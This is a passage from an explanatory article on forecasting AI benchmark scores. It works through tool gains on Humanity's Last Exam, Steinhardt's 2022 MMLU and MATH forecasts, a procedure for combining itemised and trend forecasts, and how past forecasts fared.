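With 1,024 possible answers and one bit of information, accuracy can't exceed 20%. The bound is loose, since it allows 10% accuracy with no information, when guessing would earn 0.1%. It also holds only if the answer can't be inferred from other facts, which is a reasonable assumption for an obscure birthday but not for many HLE questions. *I* is also hard to measure, so a forecaster can't use the bound to estimate how many facts a particular model could still recover.

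Extra guessing still counts as a gain in a forecast of plain accuracy, because a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which accounts for incorrect answers, was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Answering more questions could therefore raise the record for accuracy without raising the record for net score.

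### Calculators and web search

A calculator or code interpreter prevents mistakes in carrying out a calculation. Sprague and colleagues had models turn mathematics and logic problems into formal plans, such as short programs, and then either work through the plan themselves or pass it to software that ran it. The software did better in most settings. Chain of thought and code therefore fix many of the same errors, so a forecaster shouldn't add their full gains. On a knowledge benchmark, code helps mainly with questions that need calculation.

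Retrieval finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. With web search, the model can write its own queries and read the results. Retrieval and web search are the only methods in this group that can supply a fact the model never stored.

Search also makes longer thinking more useful. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, almost twenty times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by more than ten percentage points. Search and longer thinking can therefore produce a larger gain together than separate tests of each would suggest.

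Several developers' results show how much tools raise scores on HLE. The first five rows below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card with results as of February 2026, and the last two are Anthropic's own scores. The final column divides the gain by the gap between the no-tools score and a ceiling of 84%.

| Model | No tools | Search and code | Gain | Share of headroom |
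|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 22% |

Stronger models tend to gain fewer points from tools, but the share of headroom they gain shows no clear trend. To estimate the next model's score with tools, a forecaster could take its no-tools score and add between a fifth and a third of the headroom. This range is based on only seven models, and the results don't separate the effect of search from that of code.

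*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) has since raised the record with tools to 74.2%, scored by Claude Fable 5.2. That is above 72%, the lower end of the working range for HLE's ceiling. Search may have helped the model match some wrong answers in the key, for example by finding the same mistaken source that the question writer used. If not, the 72% estimate is too low. Either way, that estimate is no longer useful for forecasting scores with tools, and it deserves less weight in forecasts of scores without them.

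### Comparing these methods with more training

Ten points on MATH and ten points on SimpleQA are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

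1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure its score *p\** with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to score *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

GPT-3's MMLU scores allow a rough estimate of the gain from including examples in the prompt. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% without examples. With examples, the 13-billion version scored 26.0% and the 175-billion version 43.9%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of model size between those two points, a model with about 71 billion parameters would score 37.7% with examples. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size. The compute-equivalent gain from examples was therefore about 175/71, or 2.5.

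Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Chain of thought had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks but used about ten times as much compute per answer. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools, beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, a gain of more than 20. The extra training took about 0.1% as much compute as the original run.

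The estimates are rough because they come from other researchers' published results. Many are lower bounds, from cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The gains also depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's instruction training produced a gain of over 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Multiplying the gains of two techniques is valid only if the techniques fix different errors.

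In principle, a forecaster can convert a compute-equivalent gain into points. A gain of 5 is 0.7 of a tenfold increase in compute on a log scale. At the earlier rate of 5.3 index points per tenfold increase, that is 3.7 index points, or 5 to 9 points on HLE starting from the current 54.8%. But this works only if the gain was measured on similar questions and relative to how the tester ran the record-holding model. If that run already used the technique, the remaining gain is 1, which adds no points.

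### What to add to a forecast

The sample HLE question excludes tools and voting by the tester, and the record-holding models already reason before they answer. Better prompts, examples and requests for chain of thought should therefore add almost nothing. The remaining source of gains is further progress in training models to reason.

The capability index offers a rough estimate. It has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. If better reasoning accounts for the other 8, it will add 5.3 index points in the two-thirds of a year to June 2027. With a ceiling of 84%, that converts to 7 to 12 points on HLE, before allowing for the chance that nobody publishes an eligible score. The lower end is safer because the index mostly covers coding, mathematics and other reasoning tasks, while HLE also tests obscure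 facts. Since this estimate comes from the trend, its agreement with the trend forecast isn't independent support.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Method | Date of evidence | Typical gain in points | Already in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 2025 | About 0 between sensible prompts (Meincke and colleagues) | Yes |
| Few-shot examples | 2020–2026 | +6 on MMLU for GPT-3; 10 to 23 lost on school mathematics for a small specialised model (Pushkin and colleagues) | Yes, where they help |
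| Request for chain of thought | 2024–2025 | +3 on MMLU for ordinary models (Sprague and colleagues); −3 to +3 on GPQA Diamond for reasoning models (Meincke and colleagues) | Yes |
| Majority voting | 2022–2026 | +17 on MATH for Minerva; 0 to +4 on SimpleQA (Zhao and colleagues) | Often not, but many rules exclude it |
| Trained reasoning | 2024 | +12 on MedQA from GPT-4o to o1-preview, both without examples (Nori and colleagues) | Yes, except for future improvements |
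| Longer thinking by a reasoning model | 2025–2026 | About 0 on most factual tests (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, if the tester used high effort |
| Search and code | 2026 | +5.5 to +15.8 on HLE (Google DeepMind and Anthropic) | Only in records that allow tools |

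## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecast can't simply add up the possible gains, because some methods fix the same errors, others may not arrive by the deadline, and the list omits methods that haven't been invented yet. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts show the whole calculation for two benchmarks, and the MMLU forecast contains a mistake that other forecasters could easily repeat.

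### The MMLU forecast of July 2022

Steinhardt's research group spent an hour on the two forecasts. They listed considerations, looked up figures, made first guesses, discussed them and revised. For MMLU, the question was the highest score that anyone would publish by 30 June 2023, excluding models that had trained specifically on MMLU data. The group started with the leaderboard:

| Model | Date | MMLU |
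|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | 32.4% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | – | 43.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, few-shot | July 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, fine-tuned | July 2020 | 53.9% |
| UnifiedQA | October 2020 | 48.9% |
| Gopher, few-shot | December 2021 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla, few-shot | March 2022 | 67.5% |

The July 2020 dates must refer to the model rather than the test, because MMLU came out that September.

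The rate of progress depends on which rows the forecaster compares. From few-shot GPT-3 to Gopher, the score rose by 0.9 points a month, but from Gopher to Chinchilla it rose by 2.5. Steinhardt settled on 1.2 points a month, which is also the average over the 20 months from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. Scores on other benchmarks had often jumped early and then slowed, so Steinhardt assumed that progress would continue at 75% of that rate:

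1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points a year.

The group then looked for specific gains. On MMLU's 19 science, technology and mathematics subjects, Google's Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the other 38 would therefore gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance of happening, since Google owned one model and DeepMind the other, and someone would have to train a new one. More than half of the 6.7 points came from majority voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on those subjects, and the combination would have added only 3.0 points.

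Steinhardt expected about five more points from other easy gains, bringing the score to 79.2%. About three of those would come from further progress in the technical subjects. The others would come from calculators, better chain of thought in the remaining subjects and possibly retrieval, which Steinhardt gave a 20% chance of mattering. Steinhardt noticed that fine-tuning had added ten points to GPT-3's score, but didn't include it among these gains.

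All of these gains required someone to publish a better model. Steinhardt counted six papers since the start of 2019 that advanced the state of the art for language models in general, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. That estimate was probably too high, because three of the six appeared between December 2021 and April 2022, which suggests the rate was rising.

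The trend gave 85% and the list of gains gave 79.2%. Steinhardt combined them into a median of 83%, then lowered it to 82% to allow for a year without a new model. The final forecast put the 18th percentile at 74%, the 25th at 77% and the 75th at 89%.

### The same gain counted twice

The trend figure of 85% counts the gain from combining Minerva and Chinchilla twice. It adds 10.8 points of expected progress over the next year to 74.2%, a hypothetical score that already includes that gain. The 10.8 points also cover it, because they estimate progress from every source, including developers borrowing each other's methods. Adding them to the actual record of 67.5% gives 78.3%.

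Correcting the list of gains also lowers its estimate. If we count 65% of the combination's 6.7 points, the estimate becomes 67.5 + 4.4 + 5 = 76.9%. The two corrected estimates average 77.6%, more than four points below Steinhardt's median.

A forecaster could reasonably start at 74.2%, because Minerva already existed and a better MMLU score was within reach, though not yet published. But Steinhardt's rate of 1.2 points a month came from published scores. A forecaster who starts from the attainable score would have to measure past progress by attainable scores too, and then subtract something for reporting lag at the deadline.

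A smaller correction works in the opposite direction. Chinchilla's score dated from March 2022, so the deadline was 15 months after the last data point, not 12. At 0.9 points a month, that gives 81.0%. This is probably a little high, because a line through record-setting scores estimates the score of a new record-holder on its release day, and on most days the record is already some months old. A consistent trend forecast would have been between 78.3% and 81.0%.

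The record reached 86.4% by the deadline, so counting the gain twice happened to move the forecast in the right direction. On a benchmark where progress slowed, the same mistake would have made the forecast worse.

### The MATH forecast

Steinhardt's MATH forecast relied more on the list of gains. The record was Minerva's 50.3%, and his group looked at how Google had achieved it and what Google had not done.

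| Possible improvement | Estimated gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among sampled answers | 8 points, at most 25 | A smaller Minerva found a sound solution within 256 samples for at least 68% of problems, 25 points more than its majority vote got right |
| Fine-tuning on more technical text | About 5 points | Google had used 26 billion of the 38.5 billion tokens it collected |
| A better-trained base model | About 4 points | Minerva's base model, PaLM, had too little training text for its size |
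| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 | Researchers were working on it actively |
| A larger model | About 2 points | Expensive, so it might not happen |

The group estimated the gain from a better-trained base model by treating it as an increase in model size. Chinchilla performed about as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added seven points to its MATH score. If the score rises with the logarithm of size, a fourfold increase would add 7 × log 4/log 8.7, or 4.5 points.

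The midpoints of the five estimated gains add up to 23 points. Steinhardt's median was 21, with a 25th percentile of 14 and an 80th percentile of 28, assuming Google or another large organisation tried to improve the score. The group also estimated that calculation mistakes caused about 30% of the remaining errors, or 15 points. Steinhardt was right not to add those 15 points to the list, because better selection among answers would fix many of the same mistakes.

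The list and the trend both gave a forecast of 71%, but the two estimates weren't independent. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would bring it to 85.1%. Steinhardt guessed that progress would slow to 60% of that rate, which gives 71%. He chose 60% rather than something lower partly because so many easy gains remained.

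Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. He estimated an 18% chance of a year without a better general model and a 33% chance of a year without an important paper on mathematics. Multiplying these gives 6%, but his forecast was higher because both are more likely in a slow year for the whole field, and because a new paper might not include results on MATH or might leave out some of Minerva's methods.

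The resulting median was 71%, which Steinhardt raised to 73% because forecasters on the public site Metaculus had a median of 74%. Forecasters on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, had a median of only 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. Steinhardt thought the MMLU figure was too low, because combining two existing models would already beat it. Itemised forecasts are good for catching estimates that fall below what known methods can almost certainly achieve.

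### A procedure for combining gains

Steinhardt combined the estimates by intuition. The following procedure makes each step explicit, so that someone else can check it.

1. **Fix the start and the ceiling.** Take the current record *s* under the rules of the question and the estimated ceiling *C*. The gap is *C* − *s*.
2. **Express each gain as a share of the gap.** If a method raised a similar model's score by *d* points from *a*, its share is *f* = *d*/(*C* − *a*). Reduce it if the record-holding model already uses part of the method.
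3. **Estimate the chance of each gain.** The chance *p* should cover both that a developer delivers the gain and that an eligible score appears by the deadline.
4. **Multiply what remains.** For gains that all happen, the score is *C* − (*C* − *s*)(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)… For the average outcome, replace each *f* with *pf*, provided that the gains are independent.
5. **Correct for overlap.** Decide whether the methods fix more or fewer of the same errors than multiplication assumes.
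6. **Allow for steps backward.** New models can score worse than old ones, and testers can change how they grade.
7. **Add an item for methods not on the list.**
8. **Average the result with a trend forecast.**

The share of errors that an improvement fixes carries over from one model to another better than the number of points it adds. Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's MATH score, about a quarter of the gap to 100%. It can't add 17 points to a model that already scores 90%, but it might still fix a quarter of that model's errors. The HLE gains from tools fit this pattern, since stronger models gained fewer points but closed a similar share of the gap. Forecasts based on shares can still be too optimistic, because the errors that remain after each improvement tend to be harder to fix.

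Multiplication assumes that each method fixes the same proportion of errors whether or not the other has already been applied. Suppose one method fixes 35% of the errors and another fixes 15%. If they have no errors in common, together they fix 50%, and addition is correct. If the first method also fixes every error the second fixes, together they fix only 35%. Multiplication gives 44.75%. A forecaster who has both methods' answers to the same questions can count the overlap directly. Without those answers, the forecaster has to estimate it. Two methods that target the same cause of error, such as voting and longer reasoning, probably overlap more than multiplication assumes. Web search and longer reasoning can overlap less, or even help each other, since a model needs to think about what it finds.

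The chances can depend on each other as well. Several gains usually arrive in the same new model, so they succeed or fail together. The simplest solution is to separate out the chance *q* that no eligible model beats the record, then estimate the gains for the case where one does. The overall median is then the percentile

(0.5 − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

of the distribution for that case. With Steinhardt's 18% for MMLU, it's the 39th percentile, so even a fairly small chance of no progress lowers the median noticeably.

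If a developer's next model scores lower than its last one, the change for that developer is negative, but the record stays the same. In a forecast of the record, the possibility of a weaker model therefore only reduces the chance of a gain. Changes in grading can raise or lower a record even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that improved grading had slightly raised scores across the tests it was updating, including HLE. The firm measured Claude Fable 5 at 53.3% on HLE in June and has also listed the same model at 55.5%. The new grading or a repeat run could explain the difference.

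The item for unlisted methods is the hardest to estimate. Reasoning training shows how large it can be. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models came out as it did before, so a forecaster who listed only established methods in early 2024 could have missed more than half of the later progress. Discoveries that large are rare, and the historical rates behind the listed gains already include some of the smaller ones, so a forecaster who took those rates from a trend should make this item small.

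### A forecast for HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond is a good test of the procedure because it has headroom but almost no history. The example question is what the highest score listed by Artificial Analysis will be on 30 June 2027. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt at the 1,000 questions, without tools, and another model judges the answers. Images are included in 272 of the questions. A model that can't read images sees only the text of these but is still graded on all 1,000. To beat the current high of 68% without getting any of these right, it would have to answer more than 93% of the other 728 correctly, so a text-only model is very unlikely to set the record.

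The forecast starts from the 68% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has probably beaten that score already. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives it 65 points on an overall index that includes HLE-Diamond, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 in October. The forecast below counts any gain from Fable 5.2 as part of the expected progress.

The other inputs are assumptions:

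| Assumption | Values | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 90%, 95% or 98% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| No new score above 68% | – | 5% |
| Share of the gap closed by better reasoning | 20%, 35% or 50% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Share closed by scale and data | 15%, otherwise 0 | 80% |
| Share closed by unlisted methods | 20%, otherwise 0 | 25% |

The last three rows apply only if there is a new record.

The 95% ceiling is a guess based on the assumption that HLE-Diamond excludes most of the original exam's faulty questions. Nobody has published an audit to confirm this.

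The shares for reasoning and for scale come from the estimates for the original HLE over the same period. Better reasoning added 7 to 12 points there, or 24% to 41% of the 29-point gap, and scale and data added about 5 points, or 17%. A recent release suggests that shares of this size are realistic. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports scores on the original HLE with tools of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 and 67.7% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 therefore closed 40% of the gap that Opus 5.5 had left if the ceiling is 84%, or 20% if the ceiling is 100%. Fable models are more expensive than Opus models, so some of the difference may come from size rather than from progress over time.

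The chance of no new record is only 5% because Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond as part of its index, which should keep reporting lag short. A bigger risk is that Artificial Analysis redesigns the index and drops HLE-Diamond before testing many new models on it. According to IT之家, version 4 appeared in January 2026 and version 5 in October. Another nine-month gap would put version 6 just after the deadline, but it could come earlier.

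In the central case, the ceiling is 95%, reasoning closes 35% of the gap, scale and data close 15%, and no unlisted method appears. The score is then

95 − 27 × 0.65 × 0.85 = 80.1%.

Adding the two shares would give a score of 81.5%. If scale and data fixed only errors that better reasoning also fixes, the score would be 77.5%. The assumption about overlap can therefore change the forecast by up to four points with only two gains, and by more with a longer list.

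### From one number to a distribution

The assumptions allow 36 combinations of ceiling and gains, plus the case with no new record. Each combination has a score and a probability. The probability of the central case, for example, is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 11.4%.

To get the distribution, we sort the 37 cases by score and add up their probabilities, starting from the lowest score. The running total is 42% at a score of 79.0% and passes 50% at 80.1%, the median. The 10th percentile is 75.0%, the 25th is 77.5%, the 75th is 82.5% and the 90th is 84.7%.

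This range is narrower than it should be. The calculation treats the gains as independent once there is a new record, although a good year for reasoning research may also be a good year for pretraining. It also allows only a few values for each assumption, and all of them came from the same forecaster. Forecasters usually correct for this by widening the range by hand, based on the errors of earlier forecasts.

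To find out which assumption matters most, the forecaster can fix each one at a low and a high value in turn, leave the others uncertain, and recalculate the median.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Median score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share closed by better reasoning | 20% and 50% | 76.6% to 83.5% | 6.9 points |
| Ceiling | 90% and 98% | 77.8% to 81.4% | 3.6 points |
| Unlisted methods | None and 20% of the gap | 79.0% to 82.4% | 3.4 points |
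| Scale and data | None and 15% of the gap | 77.7% to 80.3% | 2.6 points |
| Chance of no new record | 20% and 0% | 78.6% to 80.1% | 1.5 points |

The gain from better reasoning has by far the largest effect on the forecast, so it is the estimate most worth refining. HLE-Diamond makes this easier because Artificial Analysis reports separate scores for its reasoning and knowledge halves. Suppose the best model scored 80% on the reasoning half and 56% on the knowledge half. With the same ceiling for both, only 7.5 of the 27 missing points would be in the reasoning half. Fixing 40% of the errors there would add just three points to the total, and the 35% share assumed above would be too high unless better reasoning also improved recall. The 35% assumption would be easier to defend if the two halves had similar scores.

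The ceiling is the second-largest source of uncertainty, which specialists could reduce by rechecking a sample of questions. Unlisted methods add almost as much uncertainty, but no amount of checking would reduce it much.

When a new result raises the starting score, the two shares have to shrink along with the gap, because part of the expected progress has already happened. Suppose Fable 5.2 scored 74%. Applying the original shares to the smaller gap would give 95 − 21 × 0.65 × 0.85 = 83.4%, which repeats the mistake in the 2022 MMLU forecast. If the forecaster expected Fable 5.2 to score about 74%, the forecast should stay at 80.1%, which means closing 29% of the new gap instead of 45% of the old one. The forecast should rise only to the extent that 74% exceeds what the forecaster expected.

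### A trend for the same benchmark

HLE-Diamond is too new to have a trend of its own, but a forecaster can borrow one. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, which adds 9.3 points in the eight months to the deadline. On the original HLE, two pairs of models gave slopes of 0.075 and 0.141 per index point. With the midpoint of 0.108 and a ceiling of 95%, the S-curve calculation is

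ln(68/27) + 9.3 × 0.108 = 1.93, which converts back to 83%.

The lower slope gives 79% and the higher one gives 86%. All three figures depend on the assumptions that Opus 5.5 was on the index's trend line when it scored 68%, and that HLE-Diamond scores rise with general capability as scores on the original do.

The original exam's history gives a rougher check. The best HLE score rose from about 8% at launch in January 2025 to 48.4% by 12 February 2026, when Live Science reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record. Given a ceiling of 84%, developers closed 53% of the gap in just over a year. At the same pace, they would close about 38% of HLE-Diamond's gap in eight months and reach 78%. This probably underestimates progress, since the early scores came from the flat part of the S-curve.

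The trend forecast should have a wider range than the three slopes give, because typical errors in back-tests were 6 to 8 points. The ceiling leaves less room here for the score to land above the forecast. The trend row below uses a median of 83% and an assumed spread of about 6 to 8 points.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised | 75% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 85% |
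| Trend | 73% | 79% | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Average of the two | 74% | 78% | 82% | 85% | 87% |

The last row averages the two forecasts percentile by percentile. Another option is to mix them by giving each a 50% chance of being correct. Mixing gives a similar median and usually a wider range when the two disagree strongly.

### How much weight to give each forecast

The main argument for the trend is that it includes discoveries nobody can name in advance. Someone who lists methods can count only the ones they have heard of, and leading developers keep many of theirs secret. Trends are also much easier to test. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of extending a trend by applying each one, as a fixed formula, to older data. Nobody can test an itemised forecast this way, because anyone writing a list for 2023 today already knows which methods worked. Release dates are also public, while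 developers of frontier models have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use.

Itemised forecasts can account better than trend lines for things that past scores don't reflect, such as a faulty answer key, a new ban on tools, a finished model that its developer will release next month, or a change in what drives progress. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in early 2025, soon after the first reasoning models came out, and warned that the forecasts might be too low because their method didn't account for models using more compute to answer each question. Someone making an itemised forecast at that time would probably have listed reasoning first.

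A forecast based on a list of methods tends to be too low if it leaves out unknown methods, and too high if it assumes every method on the list will succeed. A forecast based on a trend tends to be too high if it ignores a ceiling that scores are close to, and too low just after a discovery has sped up progress.

The scores used to fit a trend also determine which gains it already includes. Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. One used only scores from their own simple agent software and predicted 54%. The other added the best published results, many from heavily tuned software, and predicted 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple software and 62.2% with the best public version. A forecaster could add a separate estimate of the gain from tuning to the 54% forecast, which includes none, but adding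 it to the 87% forecast would count that gain twice.

I would give the trend most of the weight when a benchmark has at least a year of comparable scores, the best score is in the middle of the range, and the deadline is within about a year. Steinhardt similarly relied more on the historical rate for MMLU, which had a longer and steadier record, than for MATH. I would give the list more weight when the benchmark is new, scores are near the ceiling, or the rules differ from those used for past scores. HLE-Diamond is new, but its scores still have room to rise, so equal weights seem reasonable. The choice doesn't matter much here, because any set of weights puts the median between 80% and 83%.

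Averaging helps most when the two forecasts make different mistakes. If each has a typical error of 6 points and the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 4.2 points, or 5.2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The HLE-Diamond forecasts are probably more correlated than that. The reasoning item is based on the rise in the same capability index that the trend extends, and both forecasts use the same guess for the ceiling. If that index stalls or the ceiling is 85%, both will be too high. A list that used an audit of missed questions to estimate the gain from reasoning would add more information, even if its estimate was less precise.

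When the two forecasts are far apart, the forecaster should look for the reason before averaging them. Suppose the list had given 72% for HLE-Diamond and the trend 83%. The list might have left out a method that developers already use, or the trend might depend on gains that can't be repeated, such as those from models learning an unfamiliar question format. Averaging the two to get 77.5% would hide the disagreement, while finding the error could move the forecast most of the way toward one of the two estimates.

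## Checking forecasts against results

The first public forecasts of MMLU and MATH scores were far too low. Steinhardt's research group commissioned them from Hypermind in August 2021 and funded $5,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts on each benchmark. The forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH. The actual scores were 67.5% and 50.3%, both far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions.

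The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low because Google published Minerva's 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high, since the record was then about 7%. The forecasters' real mistake was assigning almost no probability to such a large jump.

The same contest covered two computer vision benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on the one that tests resistance to images altered to fool the model. Both results fell within the range the forecasters had considered possible.

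### The second round

Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 did much better. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution and the MATH result at the 41st. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was slightly more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged it slightly better overall. His forecasts weren't independent of the crowd's, because Metaculus had led him to raise his MATH median by two points. Without that change, his MATH median would have been closer to the result.

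Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's published reasoning. Their MATH forecast was reasonable, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution.

| Forecaster and deadline | Benchmark | Central forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
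| Hypermind, June 2023 | MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 |
| Hypermind, June 2023 | MATH | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 |
| Steinhardt, June 2023 | MMLU | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 |
| Steinhardt, June 2023 | MATH | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 |

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, generalists with strong track records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened:

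| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the MMLU result about three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off because they were more optimistic. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

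Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend formula. The no-change formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It would work poorly for a benchmark. Its forecast for MMLU in June 2023 would have been 18.9 points too low.

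### Grading the reasons

A forecast can be close for the wrong reasons, so it helps to check the individual estimates behind it. Steinhardt could do this because he had published his list of possible gains in advance. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics set the new record on MATH, and in 2023 he guessed how much each factor had contributed to that result.

| Source of gain on MATH | Estimate in 2022 | Attribution in 2023 |
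|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among sampled answers | 8 points, at most 25 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on more technical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | About 4 | 4 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining data | Not listed | 2 |

The attributions add up to 18 points, although the score rose by 19.3. They are also guesses, since nobody outside OpenAI could test the factors separately. For instance, the eight points for chain of thought come from an experiment on another model, in which training similar to OpenAI's raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 74% to 82%. OpenAI had trained its model on the model's own correct solutions, but only so that it would write them in a consistent step-by-step format.

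If the guesses are roughly right, the forecast was much more accurate in total than for individual items. The midpoints of the 2022 estimates add up to 23 points, five more than the attributed gain. The errors on individual items also add up to 23 points if their signs are ignored, but most of them cancelled in the total. An itemised forecast can therefore predict the total well even if its author is wrong about which method will matter most.

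Two of the errors are easy to repeat. Steinhardt estimated the gain from a larger model as if its training data would stay the same, but developers usually train larger models on more data. He also assumed that the next record-holder would be fine-tuned on at least as much mathematical text as Minerva. OpenAI used about 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion, although OpenAI's text may have been better filtered.

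OpenAI built a better method for selecting among answers, and it added about ten points, roughly as much as Steinhardt had forecast. He excluded that result because the training data broke the question's rules, so better selection contributed zero to the official score.

For MMLU, Steinhardt correctly expected most of the improvement to come from better general-purpose models. GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt, without retrieval or new chain-of-thought methods, so its gain must have come mainly from training. Steinhardt credited scale, which he thought he had slightly underestimated. OpenAI published too little about GPT-4's training data to show whether extra mathematical text also helped.

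### Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025

Some later forecasts were too high. When they released HLE in January 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Whether they did depends on the rules:

| Questions | Tools | Best score found by 31 December 2025 | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | No | 41.0%, Gemini 3 Deep Think | No |
| Full set | Yes | 53.0%, Zoom Federated AI | Yes |
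| Text only | Yes | 55.2%, Zoom Federated AI | Yes |

*Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reports the score without tools. Google's system still scored only 48.4% in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% in April, scoring 56.8%, so on the strictest reading the expectation was about three months too early.

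With tools, the result was very close. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. The 53.0% score appeared on 29 December, two days before the end of the year. It comes from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which lists Zoom's own system alongside its competitors' and relies on the scores each developer reported.

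xAI had already reported in July that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text-only questions. The same system scored 44.4% on the full set. Zoom found no mention of xAI filtering leaked HLE questions out of the search results, though xAI may have done so without saying it.

"Plausible" is also too vague to grade, because it could mean a 20% chance or a 70% chance. If the predicted event didn't happen, that would be unremarkable for a 20% forecast but would count modestly against the forecaster for a 70% one.

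### The AI Digest survey

The forecasting project AI Digest asked people to predict scores for the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, mostly of coding and computer use. FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, was the closest to a knowledge benchmark. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

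| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
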